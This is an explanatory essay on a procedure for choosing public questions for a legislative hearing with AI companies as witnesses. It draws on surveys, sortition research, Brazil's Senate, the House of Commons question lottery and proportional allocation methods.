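| 1 | Publishes its rules, including how it will divide the ten slots |
| 1–3 | Surveys a random sample of 300 people and lets anyone submit a question online |
| 4 | Merges duplicates and publishes what it merged |
| 5 | Compares the list with an expert catalog of AI risks |
| 6 | Fills most of the slots |
| 7 | Audits the slate and fills the last slots |
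| 8 | Holds the hearing and publishes what it left out and why |

### Asking a random sample

The survey asks 300 randomly chosen adults, "What, if anything, worries you about AI, now or in the future?" People can name several concerns, then say which is greatest and write a question about it for the witnesses. Because there is no list to choose from, they can raise a danger that nobody on the committee has thought of.

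A sample of this size is good at finding concerns. If a share p of the public has a concern, the probability that at least one person in a random sample of n has it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of people share a concern, the chance that none of the 300 respondents has it is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The survey therefore has about a 99.8% chance of reaching at least one person with that concern.

| Share of the public with the concern | 10 people | 40 people | 150 people | 300 people | 3,000 people |
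|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 14% | 26% | 95% |

The column for ten people shows why a lottery is a poor way to fill all the slots. If the committee drew ten people at random and asked their questions, the greatest worry of 2% of the public would have only an 18% chance of coming up. The greatest worry of 20% would still have an 11% chance of being missed.

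These figures assume that everyone who has a concern mentions it. If only a quarter do, the chance of finding a concern held by 2% of people in a sample of 300 falls to 78%, which is a good reason to let people name more than one concern.

A committee that can't afford a larger random survey could survey 150 people and still have a 95% chance of finding a concern held by 2% of the public. The smaller sample would give a less precise estimate of how common each concern is, and even a sample of 300 gives only a rough one. If 12% of the public worried most about children using chatbots and 10% about losing control of AI, about a quarter of samples of 300 would show a tie or the wrong order. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, note that ranking the top three issues for an agenda may take much more precision than a majority vote, because small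 errors can have large political consequences.

### People who decline to take part

A committee can invite people at random, but it can't make them respond. Organizers of citizens' assemblies face the same problem. They choose participants by lottery, a method called sortition, and usually balance the selection by age, region and similar traits. They invite a large random group, then draw the final panel from those who volunteer.

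Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, had 110 members. Its organizers wrote to 30,000 households with an estimated 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715, or 2.9%, volunteered. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer. The 2.9% rate is typical. Spada and Peixoto found a median of 4% across 343 assemblies and similar events.

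Organizers can correct part of this skew by giving people from reluctant groups a better chance in the final draw. If qᵢ is the estimated probability that person i volunteers when invited, and the panel has k seats, Flanigan and colleagues give each person in the pool this chance of selection:

k × (1/qᵢ) / (sum of 1/q for everyone in the pool)

Someone from a group where 1% volunteer is then four times as likely to be drawn from the pool as someone from a group where 4% do. This offsets the difference in volunteering, so both had about the same chance of a seat before the invitations went out. In a simulated population, the usual selection method gave some people less than half of an equal chance, while this method gave everyone a nearly equal chance.

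A selection formula can choose only from people who volunteer. Only four people in the climate pool said they were not at all concerned about climate change, although proportional representation would have given that group six or seven seats. People who don't worry about AI may likewise ignore an invitation to discuss it, which would make the public look more alarmed than it is. Spada and Peixoto add that quotas for age or education don't correct for traits that organizers can't observe, such as a dislike of public meetings.

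Refusals to answer a survey distort estimates of how common a concern is more than they reduce the chance of finding it. If 2% of people held a concern and were half as likely as others to answer, a sample of 300 responses would still have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but the concern would look about half as common as it is. If none of them answered, no sample would be large enough to reveal the concern.

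The skew also affects whether the public accepts the result. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports an experiment with 1,308 people in which involving a citizens' panel made a decision seem more legitimate, but much of that gain disappeared if the panel was even slightly skewed. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), 1,151 people in the UK chose which of two hypothetical members would represent them better. For a general assembly, they cared most about political alignment. For a climate assembly, when they could not see a member's politics, they cared most about the member's concern about climate change. The committee should therefore ask respondents about their party and how much they worry about AI, then publish how the sample compares with larger polls.

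A citizens' panel could also choose the questions itself, but it might miss uncommon concerns. The median panel in Spada and Peixoto's data has 40 members, so there is only a 55% chance that at least one member shares a concern held by 2% of the population. A small panel would be more useful for checking the committee staff's work. Spada and Peixoto argue that such panels are easier to justify as a safeguard against domination by organized minorities than as a representative sample of the population.

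### Taking open submissions separately

Open submissions can catch concerns so rare that the survey would probably miss them. If 0.1% of adults in this country share a concern, that is 50,000 people. If one in 5,000 of them writes in, the committee gets ten submissions about it.

Brazil's Senate has collected questions from the public for its hearings since 2015. *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck's December 2025 testimony to a US House subcommittee, describes the process. People submit questions online or by a toll-free phone line, before or during the hearing. Staff sort them and pass the most relevant to the committee's chair, who decides which to use. Staff also invite people who took part in earlier hearings on related subjects, which increases participation three- to fourfold.

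The Senate received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023, an average of 84 per hearing, and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024, an average of 157. Noveck says senators responded to roughly 90% of them. Answering 90% of 157 questions at two minutes each would take nearly five hours, so the 90% figure probably includes grouped or written replies.

Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, urged the House to try something similar. People would use a form to submit a question, explain why it matters and provide any supporting evidence. She expects free software to keep the cost of a pilot close to zero. Her plan does not include a random survey.

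In the example, 1,200 submissions arrive, and 500 of them are copies of a letter from artists who want payment when AI companies train models on their work. Only one of the 300 people surveyed named this as their greatest concern. If staff added the two sources together, the artists' concern would account for a third of all responses. The committee keeps them separate, so submissions add questions to the list, but only the survey determines how the representative slots are divided between subjects. A campaign can make sure the committee sees its question, but it can't gain more of those slots by sending more letters.

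The committee can manage to read all 1,500 questions because they are short. At two minutes each, they would take one person about 50 hours. By comparison, Noveck cites a UK estimate that 30,000 consultation responses took 25 analysts three months.

### Merging duplicates in public

Merging makes the list readable, but it also gives whoever does it a lot of influence. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) makes this point about participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on local projects. Officials merge and shortlist the proposals before the vote. This stage can greatly affect the result, but researchers have studied it much less than the voting.

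In May 2026 the UK House of Commons automated part of this work for written questions, which MPs send to ministers in large numbers. It added an AI tool that lists earlier questions at least 80% similar to a new one, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). Staff then decide whether the new question is a repeat. In the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a senior official said one MP had submitted 16 questions in a day, seven of which repeated the MP's own earlier questions.

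The example committee could use similar software to suggest matches, with staff making the decisions. If this leaves 90 distinct questions, the committee publishes each one with all the submissions behind it and gives people three days to object. Someone who asked whether chatbots store children's messages could object that staff had wrongly merged this with a question about chatbots giving children bad advice. If that person and the staff can't agree, a small panel drawn from the survey respondents decides.

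Witnesses should have no say in which questions are merged. In the House of Commons, ministers can group similar questions put to them if the Speaker gives permission, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Questions* (2025). Grouping saves time, but an AI company could use the same power to combine a difficult question with an easier one.

### Checking for gaps against a risk catalog

Some risks may be missing from the 90 questions because few members of the public have heard of them. To find these, staff compare the questions with an expert catalog such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that collects risks from many published frameworks. They mark each heading that has no matching question. A group of experts then proposes questions for the most serious gaps. In the example, nobody has asked whether AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or whether thieves could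 steal a powerful model's files.

Scientists have supplied questions to Congress before. Noveck describes a program run by the Federation of American Scientists in which more than 600 volunteers contributed information and questions to over 40 hearings, on subjects from clean energy to Facebook's digital currency.

The main objection is that whoever controls the catalog controls part of the agenda. Researchers choose which risks to write about, and some work for the companies that will testify. The committee can limit this power by using two catalogs from different organizations, letting each party name some of the experts, and publishing the experts' financial interests. The experts can use their slots only for subjects the public hasn't raised, and they have to explain why each gap they fill matters more than the ones they leave.

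Staff should also check the catalog against the questions, because a catalog built from research can miss what only affected people know. It could easily miss the contract that capped a chatbot company's liability at $100, which a mother described to the Senate. Staff should flag any question that fits none of the catalog's headings, so the chair sees it before choosing.

### Filling the representative slots

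Suppose the committee gives five of the ten slots to representation, two to gaps that experts find, one to a lottery and two to the chair. It could reasonably choose another split.

The survey determines which subjects get the five representative slots. With 300 people and five slots, each slot stands for 60 people. Staff divide the number of people who named each subject as their greatest concern by 60. Each subject gets as many slots as the whole-number part of its result, and any remaining slots go to the subjects with the largest fractional parts.

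| Greatest concern | People | Divided by 60 | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and pay | 84 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Scams and false information | 66 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Loss of human skills and relationships | 48 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Children using chatbots | 36 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Losing control of AI | 30 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Surveillance | 18 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Electricity and water use | 9 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Benefit decisions nobody can explain | 6 | 0.1 | 0 |
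| Other | 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

This method uses only one concern per person. If the committee also asks people which questions they approve of, it can use the Method of Equal Shares, a rule for participatory budgeting that Flanigan and Volić describe. Each of the 300 people starts with an equal share of the five slots, or 1/60 of a slot. A question gets a slot if its supporters' remaining shares add up to at least one slot. Suppose 150 people approve of several questions about jobs and nothing else. Each contributes 1/150 of a slot to the first question and has 1/100 left. Together they still have 1.5 slots, enough for a second question but not a third. Half of the public gets two of the five slots, and the other three remain for everyone else.

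Cities in the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland have used this rule in real budget votes. In Wieliczka, Poland, 18% of voters got none of the projects they had approved, compared with 28% under the usual method of funding the most popular projects. In Aarau, Switzerland, every district got at least one project. The usual method would have funded only citywide projects and projects in the central district.

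### Choosing a question on each subject

The committee now has to choose a question on each subject. It could use a pairwise survey, in which people see two questions at a time and pick the one they prefer. The simplest way to score a question is by the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the software chooses pairs at random and hides the results, no question benefits from early votes or a high position in a list.

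New Jersey has used All Our Ideas, an open-source pairwise survey tool, to survey more than 4,000 people for its task force on the future of work and over 2,200 workers for its AI task force. Noveck says the rankings guided later policy work, but she doesn't name a decision they changed. The state also wrote the statements in advance, so the workers' votes could not show what was missing from the list.

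Suppose 12 of the 90 questions are about jobs, which makes 66 possible pairs. The 84 people who named jobs as their greatest concern each compare 20 pairs, for a total of 1,680 comparisons. Each question appears in about 280 of them, enough to estimate its win rate to within about six percentage points. If two questions' win rates differ by less than that, the chair could reasonably pick the clearer question.

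The committee should not use a pairwise survey to choose the whole slate. If 60% of people prefer any question about jobs to any question about something else, every jobs question will win at least 60% of its comparisons with questions on other subjects. If the list includes 12 jobs questions, they could fill all ten slots.

### The House of Commons lottery

One slot goes to a question drawn at random from those still on the list. The UK House of Commons has long used lotteries for questions, and its rules require random selection for those that ministers answer in person (UK Parliament, 2022). For an hour-long session, a computer draws 25 MPs whose questions go on the agenda, and questions not drawn get no answer. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Questions* reports that 9,484 questions made the agenda in the 2010–12 parliamentary session and ministers answered 4,710 of them in person. The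 rest could get written answers.

Each MP who enters the draw has an equal chance, but that chance can be small. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty told a committee that he lost about 95% of the time. Even when he won, a low place on the list meant that time ran out before his question.

Parties also game the lottery by giving several MPs the same question. At the first question session after the 2024 election, at least 10 of 24 questions appeared to be party handouts, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2024). In one week that October, 42 of the 90 questions for four departments were identical to at least one other, which the Hansard Society says often indicates coordination by party managers or ministers' aides. In 1976 the Speaker was already calling such coordination "an old disease that breaks out from time to time"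 (Hansard, 1976).

Parties have many MPs submit the same question because this raises the chance that it will be drawn. If 300 MPs enter a draw for 25 places, a question that one MP submits has an 8% chance of success. If 30 MPs submit it, the chance that at least one copy succeeds rises to about 94%.

The example committee avoids this by drawing from the merged list. The artists' 500 letters count as one question there, so they have the same chance of being drawn as a question from a single person. If the committee drew from all 1,500 responses instead, the letters would have a one-in-three chance. A campaign could still write 20 versions different enough not to be merged, but anyone could spot these on the published list and object.

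Another weakness of the Commons system is that the government can remove a question after the draw. In October 2025 Obese-Jecty complained that the Cabinet Office had removed his question about the rising costs of failing government projects after it had won a place. Hansard's *Points of Order* (2025) records the Speaker's reply that transfers between departments were a matter for the government. The example committee needs a rule that no witness can remove a question, and that if the committee drops one itself, it must publish the reason and draw again.

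According to UK Parliament, the Speaker's Office at one time used the Commons draw to produce a list of speakers that reflected the balance of parties but was random within each party. A committee with several lottery slots could likewise balance them across subjects and draw questions at random within each subject. A single slot can't make the slate representative, but it gives unusual questions a chance that doesn't depend on votes, experts or the chair.

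### What a different split would change

The committee runs the JR audit from the Stanford forums before the chair fills the last two slots. With 300 people and ten slots, the quota is 30 people. If a subject counts as covered once it has a question, the largest group left out is the 18 people worried about surveillance. The JR value is 18/30, or 0.6, so the slate passes.

Other splits would give different results. The table assumes that the slots for experts, the lottery and the chair go to subjects that the survey didn't select.

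| Representation / experts / lottery / chair | Subjects in the representative slots | Largest group left out | JR value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 1 / 0 / 1 | Jobs (2), scams (2), skills, children, control, surveillance | Electricity and water, 9 people | 0.3 |
| 5 / 2 / 1 / 2 | Jobs, scams, skills, children, control | Surveillance, 18 people | 0.6 |
| 3 / 4 / 1 / 2 | Jobs, scams, skills | Children, 36 people | 1.2 |
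| 2 / 2 / 1 / 5 | Jobs, scams | Skills, 48 people | 1.6 |

Giving eight slots to representation covers more of what people worry about but leaves room for only one of the experts' gaps, so the committee would have to choose between the pathogen and the stolen model. Giving experts four slots covers both of those gaps and two others, but it breaks the JR rule for the group of 36 people worried about children and the group of 30 worried about losing control of AI. The chair would have to use the last two slots to fix this, one for each subject, which is why the audit comes before the chair's choice.

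The split also depends on the hearing's purpose. If the committee wants to know whether a bill addresses the public's concerns, representation should probably get more slots. If it wants to find dangers that existing law has missed, the experts should get more. The committee should vote on the split in the first week, before anyone knows which questions it will favor.

### What the chair keeps

Elected members may object that they answer to voters, while 300 survey respondents and a group of experts do not. Members may also know which questions a witness has avoided before. Noveck's pilot deals with this objection by letting committees ignore all of the public's questions. This makes the idea easier to adopt, but the chair could then drop an unwelcome subject without anyone noticing.

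The example committee gives up some of that freedom. Its chair controls two slots, and members can ask follow-up questions as usual. A majority of the committee can replace any other question, but it has to publish the original question and the reason for the change.

The chair can also give a slot to a small group with a lot to lose. The artists' letters don't earn them extra slots, but the chair might decide that a threat to their livelihoods deserves a question. In the example, the chair uses one slot for the artists and the other for a question about a bill the committee is considering.

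### Publishing what was left out

After the hearing, the committee publishes every question on the merged list that it did not ask and gives the reason for each. Noveck recommends a short "What We Heard" summary that explains which suggestions an institution used, which it didn't, and why. A summary alone is not enough here because it could omit the rare concerns that the procedure is designed to find. Flanigan and Volić warn against collecting people's comments, having a language model summarize them, and treating the result as a democratic judgment.

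The entry for surveillance would show that 18 of 300 people named it as their greatest concern and that the last representative slot went to a subject named by 30. The entry for benefit decisions would show that six people raised it, or 2% of the sample, which is a proportional share of only a fifth of one of the ten slots. That is a fair reason to leave it out of the hearing but not to ignore it, since the committee can send the unasked questions to the witnesses in writing, as Senate committees already do with their own questions, and publish the replies alongside them.

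People will have less reason to take part next time if nothing comes of their questions. Madrid's participation website collected more than 28,000 proposals in its first seven years, but each needed the support of 1% of the population, and Noveck reports that the city enacted only one. The example committee can't promise that an answer will change a law, but it can set a deadline for written replies and name the companies that miss it.
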